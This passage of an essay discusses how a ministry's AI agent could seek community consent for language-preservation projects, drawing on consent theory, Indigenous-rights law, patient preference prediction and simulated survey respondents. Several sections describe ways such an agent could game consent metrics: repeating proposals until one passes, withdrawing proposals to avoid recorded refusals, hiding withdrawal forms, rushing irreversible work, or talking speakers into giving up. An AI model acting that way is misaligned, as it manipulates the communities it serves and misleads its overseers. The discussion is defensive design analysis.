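Verifiers also need to check whether a vote was free, not only whether it took place. The NCIP's November 2025 draft rules would have required open voting on video, according to the Legal Rights and Natural Resources Center's *On the Draft 2025 Rules and Procedure*. A video is harder to fake than a list of signatures, but it also shows who opposed the project, which can make people less free to vote against it.

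Private interviews avoid this, and even a few can expose a false claim of unanimity. If a file records unanimous approval but only 44 per cent of adults approve, the chance that five adults picked at random would all say they approve is $0.44^5$, or less than 2 per cent. The interviews work only if people trust the interviewer. Frightened villagers will give the auditor the same answer they gave the company, and an agent that knows an audit is coming can remind them beforehand what they signed.

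For that reason audits should be random. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) lists randomisation among the defences against gaming, along with secrecy, using several measures, and choosing the measure afterwards. If a false record gains the agent $g$, exposure costs it $L$, and an audit exposes it with probability $q$, cheating pays whenever

$$(1-q)\,g > qL.$$

An agent who gains 10 from undetected cheating and loses 40 if exposed has an expected benefit from cheating as long as the chance of exposure is below 20 per cent. If auditors can reach only one village in twenty, the loss has to be at least 190 to remove that benefit. Penalties of that size also tempt an agent to hide honest mistakes. Manheim warns that secrecy undermines trust and makes people doubt that a system is fair, so the ministry should publish how audits work and keep only the choice of villages secret.

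Counting refusals would show something that a list of certificates leaves out. The 309 certificates record only communities that said yes. If a ministry also knew that agents had made 400 proposals and nobody had ever refused, it would have good reason to be suspicious. The count needs to include every attempt, because repetition can produce consent without persuading anybody. If a village's chance of approving at any one meeting is 30 per cent, depending on who comes, five independent attempts give at least one approval with a probability of

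$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83.$$

Both the 2012 rules and the April 2026 draft let a company ask for reconsideration after a refusal. An agent could also avoid having a refusal recorded by withdrawing a proposal the day before it expects to be refused. The ministry would have to register each proposal at first contact and count a withdrawal as an attempt. It should not set a target for refusals, because an agent could meet it by making proposals that nobody would accept.

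When a community withdraws its consent, this can reveal a bad consultation that every earlier check missed. On 14 October 2026, residents of Guina-ang, in the northern Philippines, retracted an agreement on geothermal studies that village officials had signed on 22 April. The Daily Tribune's *Mountain Province community retracts consent to proposed geothermal project* (2026) reports their complaint that nobody had properly informed or consulted them, and that the signatories were elected officials rather than representatives the community had appointed. The company had already taken samples in September. In Subic, the local government said that Ayta Ambala people had agreed to a dumpsite on their land. SunStar's *NCIP urges rehab of dumpsite at Aeta ancestral land in Subic* reports that the NCIP found no official record of how they had agreed, and that tribal council members said they had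 agreed only for the COVID-19 pandemic.

A withdrawal may come too late or have no effect. Lagamon believes that the NCIP can cancel a certificate it has issued, but he concedes that no specific provision gives it that power. An agent scored on how few communities withdraw could make the withdrawal form hard to find, finish the irreversible work first, or make the village dependent on the agent's payroll. Rivals could also organise a withdrawal themselves, so a withdrawal needs the same checks as a consent. The safest arrangement is to avoid rewarding the agent for a lack of withdrawals and to have it pause as soon as one arrives.

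Manheim also recommends "pre-gaming", or imagining how people could game a measure before adopting it. A ministry could do this by describing to a second agent an invented village in which most people oppose the project, then asking for the easiest way to produce a file that passes every check. If the file passes, the ministry has found a gap before it harms a real village. A stronger model may still find a gap that the second agent missed, so the ministry would have to repeat the exercise whenever it replaced the agent that runs its consultations.

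## Inferred consent and consent actually obtained

*Obtained consent* is agreement that a community has actually given after being asked. *Inferred consent* is agreement that someone attributes to a community from its behaviour, its past statements or a model of its views. A ministry tired of rigged assemblies and padded minutes might turn to inferred consent. If a language model could predict how a community would answer, the ministry could stop holding consultations and have its AI agent act on the prediction, so that nobody could rig a vote.

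### Kinds of unspoken consent

In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), A. John Simmons calls consent *express* when people state it or raise a hand, and *tacit* when they give it by silence or inaction when facing a clear, unforced choice. *Hypothetical* consent is what people would agree to if circumstances were different, for instance if they were fully rational, pressed for an answer, or simply able to give one. Simmons thinks that an appeal to hypothetical consent is really a justification by consent only when it appeals to what people would have agreed to had they been able. Other appeals to hypothetical consent show at most that an arrangement is good or acceptable.

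A ministry *presumes* consent when it treats everyone who has not objected as having agreed, as some countries do with organ donation. An agent relies on *predicted* consent when it acts on an estimate of the answer people would give.

| Kind | Example among the 400 speakers | Have they decided? |
|---|---|---|
| Express | The assembly votes for a nursery | Yes |
| Tacit | The chair asks for objections to Monday's recording, and nobody objects | Yes, if they understood and felt free to object |
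| Presumed | The ministry records every household that does not return a form | Not if they never read the form |
| Hypothetical | They would approve the nursery if they could meet, but snow has closed the roads | No |
| Predicted | A model puts support for the nursery at 90 per cent | No |

Tacit consent resembles an inference because somebody has to interpret the speakers' silence, but staying silent is still something the speakers do. It falls short of free, prior and informed consent, which requires an explicit statement, and an agent cannot easily tell whether speakers are silent because they are content or because they are afraid. Better AI could predict consent far more accurately. But even if the ministry used a perfect model to learn what the speakers would say, the speakers would still not have said it.

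### If the prediction is accurate, why ask?

There is a reasonable case for predicting a community's answer instead of asking for it. Suppose the purpose of consent is that a community should get the projects it would agree to and no others. An agent that always predicted the answer correctly would then produce the same projects as one that always asked, without the meetings. If the agent makes 50 small proposals a year and each needs a two-hour assembly of all 400 speakers, the meetings take 40,000 hours. If teaching a child the language takes 4,500 hours, grandparents could teach nearly nine children in that time. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time would make two or three mistakes a year, and badly run assemblies, like the one about filming in the lower hamlet, may be wrong more often.

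The usual reply is that consent is an act. *The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd, 1996) describes it as an exercise of will that changes other people's rights and obligations. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) explains why this seems to rule out any substitute. Owners can let others use their property, but this power has no effect until they exercise it, just as an athlete gets no medal for a race she would have won in other conditions. Similarly, a candidate cannot take a safe seat until people have voted, even if a pollster knows the result weeks ahead.

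Enoch also examines whether hypothetical consent adds anything to the reasons people would have for consenting. Suppose the agent may open the nursery because the speakers would consent, and they would consent because their grandchildren would learn the language. The grandchildren's learning then seems to justify the nursery by itself, and the imagined consent adds no further justification. This is a problem for the ministry, because an agent that reasons this way is acting on its own view of what is good for the speakers.

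Enoch still sees some value in hypothetical consent. He distinguishes *sovereignty*, which is having the final say over one's own affairs, from *non-alienation*, which roughly means that one's life fits one's deepest commitments, and argues that hypothetical consent can serve only non-alienation. An agent with an accurate model of the speakers could therefore avoid filming a funeral they would hate to see filmed. But the speakers would not have made that decision themselves, and self-determination is mainly about who decides.

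A community may also have no answer to predict yet, because people often work out what they think, and on what conditions, during the meeting. The 100 households with small grandchildren, for example, would each refuse to teach alone but might all agree to teach together. A model that predicts only yes or no would miss the speakers' condition that the nursery must close for the harvest.

### When nobody can answer

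If consent always required an act, doctors could not treat people who arrive unconscious. Enoch begins with a patient who will die without a blood transfusion. It seems that the doctors may go ahead, and that this has something to do with the fact that she would have agreed. In another of his examples, a person is about to step onto an unstable bridge, and the only bystander who knows of the danger does not speak her language. The bystander may perhaps hold her back until an interpreter arrives. Similarly, an agent might pause a villager's upload of her wedding film if she believed that only her cousins would see it, but the upload would make it public.

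These examples support acting on a guess only while nobody can give an informed answer. The doctors must ask the patient about further treatment once she wakes, and the agent must let the upload continue if the villager still wants it after an explanation. The agent can telephone the 400 speakers, so the examples don't support guessing what they want.

### Peoples who avoid contact

Asking some peoples for consent would itself harm them. Isolated peoples in the Amazon avoid outsiders, and a first contact often kills many of them through disease. Under the UN Human Rights Council's *Draft Guidelines on the Protection of Indigenous Peoples in Voluntary Isolation* (2009), they exercise their right to consent by taking no part in consultations and agreeing to no intrusion, and any contact they do not start violates their human rights. Officials may look for footprints and abandoned camps or take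 aerial photographs, but they may not treat a lack of contact as proof that nobody lives there. A state must respect these peoples' decision to stay isolated even when it is trying to protect their health. The UN human rights office published the final version, *Directrices de Protección para los Pueblos Indígenas en Aislamiento* (2012), after consultations in seven countries.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in its first judgment on isolated peoples, *Caso Pueblos Indígenas Tagaeri y Taromenane vs. Ecuador* (2024). In 1999 Ecuador created a zone for the Tagaeri and Taromenane that is permanently closed to extraction, but it did not set the zone's boundaries until 2007. In 2013 it cleared the way for oil production in Yasuní National Park without taking account of reported sightings of isolated people there.

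The Court accepted that nobody can demand an ordinary consultation with people in isolation. In every project that may affect them, the state must instead take into account their decision to stay isolated, and take precautions. It must prevent serious or irreversible harm, which here means contact, even without scientific certainty that a project will cause it. A commentary on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, calls this bold because the Court enforced precaution as a legal duty instead of using it only as an aid to interpretation.

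The judgment also concerns two sisters, aged about six and two, whom attackers took from an isolated group in 2013 after killing between 30 and 50 people. Returning the girls would have endangered them and their people. Ecuador made decisions about the girls' lives without considering their views, which the Court held it had a duty to hear. The Court ordered Ecuador to ask the elder sister whether she wanted to stay in a protection programme for victims and witnesses. It therefore allowed people's wishes to be inferred only when the state could not properly approach them to ask.

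It may still be a mistake to read avoidance as refusal. Walker and Hill's 2015 Science editorial, *Protecting isolated tribes*, argued for controlled contact. According to Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?*, Walker and Hill believe that isolated groups would seize the chance of contact if they had full information and knew that outsiders were unlikely to enslave or massacre them. Hill notes in ASU News' *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes* that formerly isolated people often say they stayed away out of fear. The UN draft calls isolation "not a voluntary choice but a survival strategy", which is hard to reconcile with its description elsewhere of isolation as the highest expression of self-determination. Sapiens' *North Sentinel Island and the Right to Be Left Alone* questions whether outsiders can speak of "choice" when they cannot communicate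 with the islanders.

Walker and Hill may well be right about why people hide. But they rely on what these peoples would do if they believed outsiders were safe, rather than on what they actually do, and outsiders often are not safe. The Court found that illegal loggers still enter the protected zone. Survival International insists in *A Dangerous Controversy* that only isolated peoples may choose to start contact. Some do choose it. National Geographic (2015) reported that Peru had made an exception to its no-contact policy for a group of Mashco-Piro that was actively seeking contact, over the objections of leaders of the region's largest Indigenous federation. Officials who infer a refusal from behaviour have to reconsider it when the behaviour changes.

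### Why inferring refusal is usually safer

If officials wrongly stay away from a people who would welcome them, the people can approach, as the Mashco-Piro did. If officials wrongly make contact, nobody can restore the isolation. Suppose welcome contact is worth 1 to a people and unwelcome contact costs them 50. If $q$ is the chance that contact is welcome, officials can expect it to do good only when

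$$q > 50(1-q),$$

which means that they must be more than 98 per cent sure.

Inferring a refusal also requires less evidence, because consent counts only if it is free and informed, while a refusal counts even if people refuse out of fear or for no reason. Whoever infers the answer, whether an oil company or an agent rewarded for obtaining consent, usually wants a yes. Allowing them to infer only a no removes most of the temptation to guess in their own favour.

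This caution can go wrong, however, if for example a ministry short of money "infers" that the speakers do not want a nursery. An inferred refusal should therefore stop an agent from intruding on people, but never excuse it from making an offer or answering a request. Holding back is also unsafe when it causes an irreversible loss, so the UN draft provides for contact protocols for when circumstances make contact unavoidable. The 400 speakers differ greatly from the Taromenane, because a question in the village hall does them no harm.

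### Predicting what patients would choose

Medical ethicists have developed the idea of predicted consent furthest. When patients can no longer decide, relatives usually try to choose as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should follow the answer. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which relatives predicted patients' choices only slightly better than chance when it was unclear which treatment was medically best.

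*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that in 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical predictor that would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of similar people. Critics objected that decisions about a patient should not be based on traits such as her age or sex. Earp and colleagues responded with a *personalized patient preference predictor*, or P4, a language model further trained on the patient's own emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. Their example is a 26-year-old woman with a severe brain injury. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue.

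Some critics think that respecting a patient requires an appreciation of her reasons, which a model may lack. Earp and colleagues reply, fairly, that nobody demands this of a relative who simply reports what the patient said. Other critics point out that patients may care about how a decision is made as well as its outcome. A woman might hate having software read her old posts, even if it predicted her wishes correctly. Earp and colleagues would let people decline the P4 in advance or limit the data it uses. This is a good answer, but it relies on obtaining consent to the inference.

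Checking the predictions is harder. Earp and colleagues concede in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), their reply to published critics, that nobody can confirm a prediction with a patient who cannot answer, and that a patient who recovers may have changed. They recommend testing predictions against what competent people say about imagined situations. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports such a test of an early prototype, whose developers include two critics of the P4, using data on 1,811 people in Switzerland. The prototype predicted whether they would want resuscitation with up to 70.6 per cent accuracy, and did better than their partners. The significance of that figure depends on how evenly people were divided, because if 65 per cent wanted resuscitation, guessing yes for everyone would have been right 65 per cent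 of the time.

The P4 is meant for people who have lost the ability to decide, so it offers no reason to stop asking the 400 speakers. It might help with the dead. If an old singer let the agent record her stories but died before saying whether the school could play them, her family could reasonably consult a model of her views alongside their own memories. Using the model while she is alive would be better still. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that a P4 could draft a person's instructions for her to correct and approve. An agent could read its predictions to each elderly singer and record her changes, which would turn the predictions into obtained consent.

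### Simulated villagers

Researchers also simulate people who could answer for themselves. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and then had a model answer survey questions as each of them. In their well-known original result, the simulations matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which repeats that figure, uses simulated adults to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy.

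A revised version of the study, which used a newer model, provides baselines for judging such figures. People repeated their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time. Simulations based on both interviews and surveys were right 72.8 per cent of the time, or 92 per cent of the rate at which people matched themselves. Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone, which requires no information about individuals, was right 59.3 per cent of the time, or 75 per cent of that rate. Simulations given only demographic facts, such as age and race, did only slightly better, at 60.4 per cent.

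The remaining errors matter for consent. In games with real money at stake, none of these simulations did much better than predicting the average choice for everyone, and agreeing to a project with real effects is arguably closer to those games than to a survey. The simulated answers also varied less than real ones, with 70 per cent of the real spread when the model had only demographic facts and 87 per cent when it had interviews and surveys. In an extreme case, if 220 speakers favoured a plan and 180 opposed it, a model that assigned everyone the majority view would be right about 55 per cent of them, but its results would show unanimous support.

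Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four language models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. They found that the models gave a narrower range of answers than real group members did, and that these answers could resemble an outsider's impression of a group more than its members' own accounts.

### Communities with little recorded text

These problems are likely to be worst for a community like the 400 speakers. Park and colleagues worked entirely in English and leave open whether their method does as well in other languages and cultures. A model that has little text from a people may fall back on views that are common in the rest of its training data. Suppose 80 per cent of the statements in its general data favour putting songs online, but only 20 per cent of the speakers do. If the model gives its general data the weight of 100 statements and has 25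 statements from the speakers, it estimates their support at

$$\frac{100 \times 0.8 + 25 \times 0.2}{125} = 0.68,$$

and infers consent from a village where four out of five people object. With 900 statements from the speakers, the estimate would fall to 26 per cent.

More text may not help if it was written by people who don't represent the community. Missionaries produced much of the early record of Wôpanâak and myaamia, and an opinion article from the United Nations (2026) warns that AI may reduce thousands of distinct Indigenous communities to a handful of stereotypes. Speakers who dislike being recorded also leave the fewest recordings. A model trained on the ministry's archive would therefore learn mainly from people who were willing to be in an archive, and would tend to overestimate how willing others are to be recorded.

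The ministry would also struggle to find out how often the model was wrong. If the speakers had made 50 collective decisions in ten years and the model predicted 47 of them correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 98 per cent. Two-hour interviews with all 400 speakers would improve the predictions, but the interviewers could use that time to ask each speaker the question directly.

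### Extrapolated volition

In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a form of hypothetical consent for all of humanity. Under *coherent extrapolated volition*, a superintelligent AI would act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. It would act only where those wishes agreed. The proposal is attractive because it does not preserve today's mistakes or give the programmers' values special weight. Yudkowsky also thought that disagreement should block an action more easily than agreement authorises one, which resembles the caution about isolated peoples.

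In Simmons's terms, though, coherent extrapolated volition concerns what idealised people would accept, so it can show at most that an outcome is good. It also suits a small people poorly. If the extrapolation assumes that everyone grew up together, it may leave out much of what the 400 speakers value because they grew up apart from other peoples. The speakers would also have no way to check a claim by the agent that their wiser selves would want every ceremony filmed.

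An agent can still offer this kind of reasoning as advice. It might tell the speakers what it thinks they would choose if they knew more, and why. They could then check the facts and decide for themselves.

### A rule for acting on inference

Taken together, these cases suggest that an agent may act on inferred consent only when four conditions hold:

1. It cannot get an answer in time.
2. Waiting would cost the community something serious.
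3. Nobody with the right to refuse has already refused.
4. People can undo the act afterwards, or it prevents a greater loss that they could not undo.

The agent must then report what it did as soon as it can and, if people object, reverse it if possible. A community can relax the rule by agreeing in advance that the agent may guess about minor matters, such as the date of a rehearsal.

Suppose a flood reaches the archive at night while the telephones are down. The agent can pay a driver to take the only copies of some old tapes to a school in the next town. The speakers have never discussed floods, but the water will ruin the tapes by morning, and the driver can bring them back the next day. The agent should send the tapes and tell the speakers once the telephones work.

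Now suppose a broadcaster offers to put a dead singer's songs online. The offer ends at midnight, and her family is in the summer pastures without a telephone. The model puts the chance that they would agree at 97 per cent. If a welcome release is worth 5 to the family and an unwelcome one costs them 300, the expected value is

$$0.97 \times 5 - 0.03 \times 300 = -4.15.$$

If the predicted probability of consent were 99.9 per cent, the expected value of the release would be about +4.7, but the rule would still forbid it. Strangers would keep their copies even if the family later objected, while the family would lose only an offer by waiting. The decision belongs to the family however well the model predicts it, so the agent should ask the broadcaster for another week.

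## When a community chooses to let a practice lapse

With another week, the dead singer's family might decide that no outsider should ever hear her songs, and the agent would have to accept that. A whole community can also let a practice *lapse*, meaning that it ends because its bearers stop practising it or passing it on. The 400 speakers, for example, might tell the ministry that they want their language to lapse. Linguists have argued for more than thirty years about how outsiders should respond to such a decision.

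### The argument among linguists

In *Endangered Languages* (1992), published in the journal Language, Hale, Krauss and colleagues urged linguists to act. Krauss calculated that children were no longer learning 149 of the 187 Native languages still spoken in the United States and Canada. He thought the coming century might see the death or doom of 90 per cent of the world's languages, and asked why linguists were so much quieter than biologists, who had listed 7.4 per cent of mammal species as endangered or threatened. He wanted linguists to record the languages closest to extinction and campaign for the others.

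The phonetician Peter Ladefoged replied the same year in *Another view of endangered languages* (Ladefoged 1992). He praised their work but said many responsible linguists disagreed with them. In Tanzania, for example, the government was spreading Swahili to unite the country and saw tribalism as a threat, so Ladefoged thought it would be irresponsible to do anything that seemed to help preserve tribalism there. He also described people who were giving up languages of their own accord. Younger Toda people in southern India wanted to honour their ancestors but also to belong to modern India, and they accepted that this meant losing Toda from daily life. In Kenya, a speaker of Dahalo told him that his teenage sons understood the language but spoke only Swahili. The man smiled as he said it because he was proud of their schooling, and Ladefoged asked who he was to say the man was wrong.

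The Tanzanian example concerns what a government wants. If the ministry wanted the 400 speakers' language to disappear for the sake of national unity, an AI whose goal rests on community consent would have no reason to help. The Toda and Dahalo examples are more relevant because at least some community members themselves were content with the loss.

Nancy Dorian, an American linguist who worked for decades with the last Gaelic speakers of a Scottish fishing community, answered Ladefoged in 1993. She argued that linguists cannot avoid politics by standing aside, and that when people give up a language to help their children advance, their grandchildren often regret it. The Dahalo father could speak for himself, but his smile was poor evidence of what his grandchildren would think about losing the language.

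Ladefoged did not want linguists to neglect such languages. Maddieson and Ladefoged (1994) described the sounds of Dahalo and Toda, including Dahalo's nasal clicks and Toda's three trills. Toda has survived so far. *Documenting India's Endangered Languages*, from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, quotes a 66-year-old woman who knows her people's oral traditions through Toda.

The linguist Salikoko Mufwene treats a change of language as an adaptation to new social and economic conditions. He complains in *Language Endangerment* that researchers have said very little about what the people who make the change gain and lose, and names Ladefoged as an exception. In a message to a linguists' mailing list, Mufwene wondered whether his colleagues could see speakers "as human beings needing to survive rather than as sources of information". But he also asked whether languages decline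 because of systems that most speakers cannot control. If so, people may be adapting sensibly to conditions they would not have chosen.

The philosopher Nikhil Krishnan revived the debate in 2026 with a New Yorker essay, *Sometimes It's O.K. to Let a Language Die*. According to its introductory line, which etan reproduces in *Reading Room*, preservationists who treat every extinction as murder can ignore speakers' decisions and the burdens of keeping a language going. Davis quotes Krishnan's point that some languages have honorifics that perpetuate caste distinctions. Lower-caste speakers might be glad to switch languages.

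The journalist Sophia Smith Galer, whose own family stopped passing on Italian in Britain, puts the blame elsewhere in *How to Kill a Language*. According to Davis, she cites two linguists who regard the lack of schooling in immigrants' languages as linguistic genocide, and who therefore blame the government rather than her mother and grandmother. If a mother speaks English to her daughter, Krishnan might see a decision and Smith Galer the result of a policy. Both could be partly right, which makes it hard for an agent to record the mother's answer as either free or not.

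Sarah Bunin Benor, who directs the Jewish Language Project, agrees with Krishnan's premise in *Let each culture decide which languages to save, and how* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). She notes that Ladino, a Jewish language related to Spanish, is gaining young speakers, while hardly anyone wants to learn Kashi, which Jews from the Iranian city of Kashan once spoke. Sabrina Hakim, who learned some Kashi from her dying father, is helping with a dictionary so that later generations can find the language. Benor considers both responses valid and thinks communities do not owe the world a revival.

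That seems right about Hakim, who knows what she is doing and why. It is less clear that the wider community has responded at all. Benor also reports that most young Iranian-American Jews do not know that their grandparents spoke anything but Persian, and they cannot decide to give up a language they have never heard of.

### Can stopping count as success?

If the agent succeeds when the bearers get what they freely choose, and they freely choose to stop, then it succeeds by helping them stop. An objective that accepted only "continue" would never have respected their choice. The agent would still get 1 point if the language continued and 0 if it ended, as under the old preservation objective, and the vote would be one more obstacle for it to get past.

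The ministry also learns more from a vote to continue if people could have voted to stop. If the speakers know that the agent will keep returning until they accept its nursery, some will accept it to end the visits, and the ministry will not know how many.

A preservation agent can succeed even as a language dies, odd as that sounds, by respecting the speakers' decision to let it lapse. The ministry's annual report could say that the agent respected that decision and that the last speaker will probably die in about 2076, but it should not say that the language was preserved.

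If an agent earned the same reward for accepting a lapse as for running a nursery for thirty years, it would also have an incentive to encourage the speakers to give up, because accepting the lapse takes far less work. It could make the language's prospects sound slightly worse than they are, or mention only the revivals that failed. As with the refusal of a single project, the designers would have to subtract the effort saved by stopping from the agent's reward. They should also let the speakers' own adviser describe the prospects.

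### Choices made after punishment or poverty

An *adaptive preference* is one that a person forms by adjusting to limited or unjust options. The philosopher Jon Elster's standard example, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), is the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A woman whose teachers beat her for speaking her language may sincerely say fifty years later that it is ugly and useless. Nobody is threatening her now, so her vote to let the language lapse would pass the ordinary tests of free consent.

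Among the Hualapai of Arizona, a preference for keeping their language out of school rested partly on a false belief. According to an account in Hale and colleagues, many people there, including teachers, thought Hualapai could not express abstract ideas. In the summers of 1973 and 1974, an elderly speaker, Jane Honga, and the linguist Akira Yamamoto made some bilingual booklets. Honga's grandchildren were surprised that anyone could write Hualapai, and more surprised that they could read it. Their father, the school's principal, became enthusiastic, and by 1981 the school board had made a bilingual programme the official core curriculum. The programme's director co-wrote this account, so readers should treat its claims of success with some caution. But a vote based on the false belief about abstract ideas would have been a poor guide to what people wanted.

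The linguist David Crystal, whom Davis quotes, thinks outsiders should make sure that a community's decision to let its language lapse is informed. He sees no essential difference between teaching people about language and teaching them about pest control. But everyone in a village wants fewer pests, whereas speakers may disagree about whether they want to keep the language. The agent can correct mistakes about what Hualapai can express, but a speaker who knows all this may still prefer to spend her evenings on something else, and that preference isn't a mistake.

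People facing hardship can still make their own decisions. Serene Khader, a philosopher who has written about adaptive preferences among poor women, argues that these women are usually able to reason about their own lives, and that outsiders should work out with them what to change. The ministry can begin by asking a second question. Suppose 300 speakers vote to stop and 100 to continue, and the adviser privately asks the 300 whether they would still want to stop if lessons were free, employers did not care which language they spoke and no school had ever punished anyone for speaking theirs. If 60 say no, stopping still wins by 240 to 160. If 120 say no, continuing would win by 220 to 180, and those pressures probably changed the result.

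People are not very good at imagining a different past, so the second figure should not replace the vote. The ministry can use it to judge whether the pressures deserve more work before anyone acts on the result. The adviser should also ask those who voted to continue a similar question. People whom city employers have always turned away may hold on to village life because they have no alternative, and an agent that examined only the votes to stop would be assuming that only those votes were shaped by circumstances.

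### Children and future members

The people with the most at stake when a practice lapses may be too young to vote or not yet born. Crystal writes that when communities have come to despise their languages, their descendants "will not be in any position to choose". A granddaughter of one of the 400 speakers could learn the language from a dictionary at thirty, but by then it might be too late to learn it from her grandmother.

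Davis points out that continuing an ancestral language also leaves the children who study it with less time for everything else, and that some will find the lessons boring or frustrating. A child who learns by spending 4,500 hours with her grandmother also gets her grandmother's company, but an hour in a classroom may be worth less to her than an hour of football.

Children can grow up with two languages, but parents sometimes think they must choose between their own language and their children's prospects. The Dahalo father's sons needed Swahili at school, but they could have learned it without losing Dahalo. Crystal recommends that children in minority groups learn the dominant language as well, and an agent should tell the speakers that children can learn both before they vote on whether to stop. The speakers may still vote to stop because they think a second language would take too much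 effort, which is a reason of their own. But they may be wrong if they vote to stop because they think keeping their language would leave their grandchildren out of work.

How much a child gains from learning the language also depends on how many others learn it. Suppose the agent finds five willing families and the rest decline. In seventy years, the five families' children could be the only fluent speakers. Saving the language for future members could then leave a few of them lonely, with nobody else to speak it with.

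Future members cannot have a veto, because any decision made now binds them in some way. Present speakers plausibly owe them much less than fluency. They could leave a record of why they stopped speaking the language, and avoid destroying things that are easy to keep. They may also owe future members serious consideration of Dorian's point about regret, since the agent can find people elsewhere whose grandparents made the same choice and let the speakers question them.

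### What the last speakers lose

In *Language Loss and Illocutionary Silencing* (2019), the philosopher Ethan Nowak argues that losing a language harms people by limiting the *speech acts* they can perform. These are things people do by speaking, such as promising, refusing or joking. Some depend on the exact words. An English advertisement can sell a chicken sandwich by rhyming "fillet" with "fill it", but a translation that kept the meaning would lose the rhyme. More serious acts depend on a word's history, or on who usually says it. They also need listeners who recognise them. A language's last speaker can still say the words of a joke, but nobody is left to understand it. Nowak calls this a form of *illocutionary silencing*, in which people speak but cannot perform the act they intend.

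Nowak's *Multiculturalism, Autonomy, and Language Preservation* gives two reasons why losing ways of speaking matters morally. First, people have a fundamental interest in having a community where others understand them in full detail. Second, they lose this because they belong to a group they did not choose, usually through unjust conditions. Nowak connects the first reason to Kymlicka's idea of a context of choice. How we speak is part of who we are to other people, so a speaker with fewer ways of speaking has less control over who they are to others. He does not claim that languages determine what people can think, and he considers the evidence for that stronger view weak.

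An obvious objection is that every change in a language would then be a harm, because slang dies and old puns stop working. Nowak accepts that all change loses something of value but thinks we can tell large losses from small ones. That is a fair reply, but somebody then has to judge how large a loss is, and the speakers seem better placed to do that than an AI agent. They might also weigh the loss against the jokes and songs their grandchildren can make in the national language.

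The argument applies most clearly to people who already speak the language. Grandchildren who never learned it have not lost the ability to joke in it. If the speakers give it up freely, under fair conditions, Nowak's second reason largely stops applying. The first still applies, because someone who voted for the lapse at 45 may badly miss conversation in the language at 90.

Younger speakers will bear more of that loss. Suppose the speakers' ages run evenly from 45 to 84, with ten people at each age, and all of them live to 95. An 84-year-old will have at least 390 other speakers to talk to for the rest of her life. A 45-year-old will have fewer than 100 after forty years and only nine in her final year. If most of the votes to stop come from older people, they will have chosen a loss that falls mostly on others. The agent should report the vote by age, and the assembly could require agreement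 from the younger speakers as well.

Nowak's argument therefore gives the speakers a reason to reconsider before they stop. It does not show that anyone may make them continue, and forcing people to speak in a particular way would be a strange way to protect their control over how they speak.

### When stopping is hard to reverse

Closing a language nursery is harder to reverse than keeping it open, because in twenty years there may be nobody able to teach. Krauss thought that people with good records and a strong enough will could still bring their language back, and revivals from old documents have since shown that this is possible. But a revival takes far more effort than teaching children while fluent grandparents are alive.

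This difference gives the speakers a reason to delay stopping, and its strength depends on the costs. Suppose ten more years of the nursery would cost them effort worth 100. If they or their children later want the language back, having it will be worth 600. With the nursery they will certainly have it, and without the nursery they have an even chance of recovering it from records. If $p$ is the chance that they will want it back, keeping the nursery open is worthwhile when

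$$p \times 0.5 \times 600 > 100,$$

so when $p$ is above one-third. If the speakers think the chance of regret is 20 per cent, they do better to close the nursery, even though closing it may be permanent.

An agent that treated irreversibility as decisive would never let any language lapse, because there is always some chance that someone will want it later. An agent could fairly ask the speakers for their own estimates of regret and show them how the answer changes with those estimates, but it should not supply the 600 itself.

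### Tayap and languages that fade without a decision

Unlike the speakers in the cases so far, many communities stop passing on a language without deciding to. Tayap is the language of Gapun, a village in Papua New Guinea that had about a hundred people when the anthropologist Don Kulick lived there in the 1980s. Adults used Tayap every day, but no child under ten spoke it. Parents told Kulick that they wanted their children to learn Tayap, and they blamed the children for refusing, since they considered them stubborn from birth.

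In *Language Shift and Cultural Reproduction* (1992), Kulick compared this explanation with the way people talked at home. Adults tended to switch to Tok Pisin, the country's common language, when they spoke to small children, especially when they wanted to be sure a child had understood. They associated Tok Pisin with knowledge, Christianity and the modern world, and Tayap with the land and with stubbornness. So the children heard less Tayap and answered in Tok Pisin, which seemed to confirm that they did not want to speak Tayap, although the village had never decided to give it up.

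In 1982, interviewers from the Hualapai school visited 59 homes and found that 92 per cent of pupils came from families whose main language was Hualapai, but that the children mostly spoke English, even at home. An AI agent that concluded from the children's speech that the community had chosen to let the language lapse would have been wrong, because the community had already made Hualapai part of its core curriculum.

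In Papua New Guinea, people may not be bothered to hear that their language is dying. *They don't see a problem* (Dobrin and Kulick, 2026) quotes a study of the Kuot language which found that most people just agree when told it is about to die. Kulick spent thirty years on a dictionary of one village's language. When he brought the villagers copies, they paged through them dutifully and put them aside. Another linguist reported that two communities asked him for English lessons instead of dictionaries or storybooks.

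Dobrin and Kulick explain this through what people in Papua New Guinea think languages are for. Learning other people's languages has long been a way to form relationships with them. Groups once learned each other's languages, but now everyone looks towards Tok Pisin, jobs, schooling and the church. Small languages are also nothing new in the country. One linguist estimated that 35 per cent of its languages never had more than 500 speakers, so a language with 400 speakers might have been about that size for centuries.

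Some Papua New Guineans object to the loss. A reader who grew up with English commented under the article that they worried about it and hoped to help preserve three languages from their ancestral lands. One comment cannot show how common this regret is, but Dorian predicted regret of this sort.

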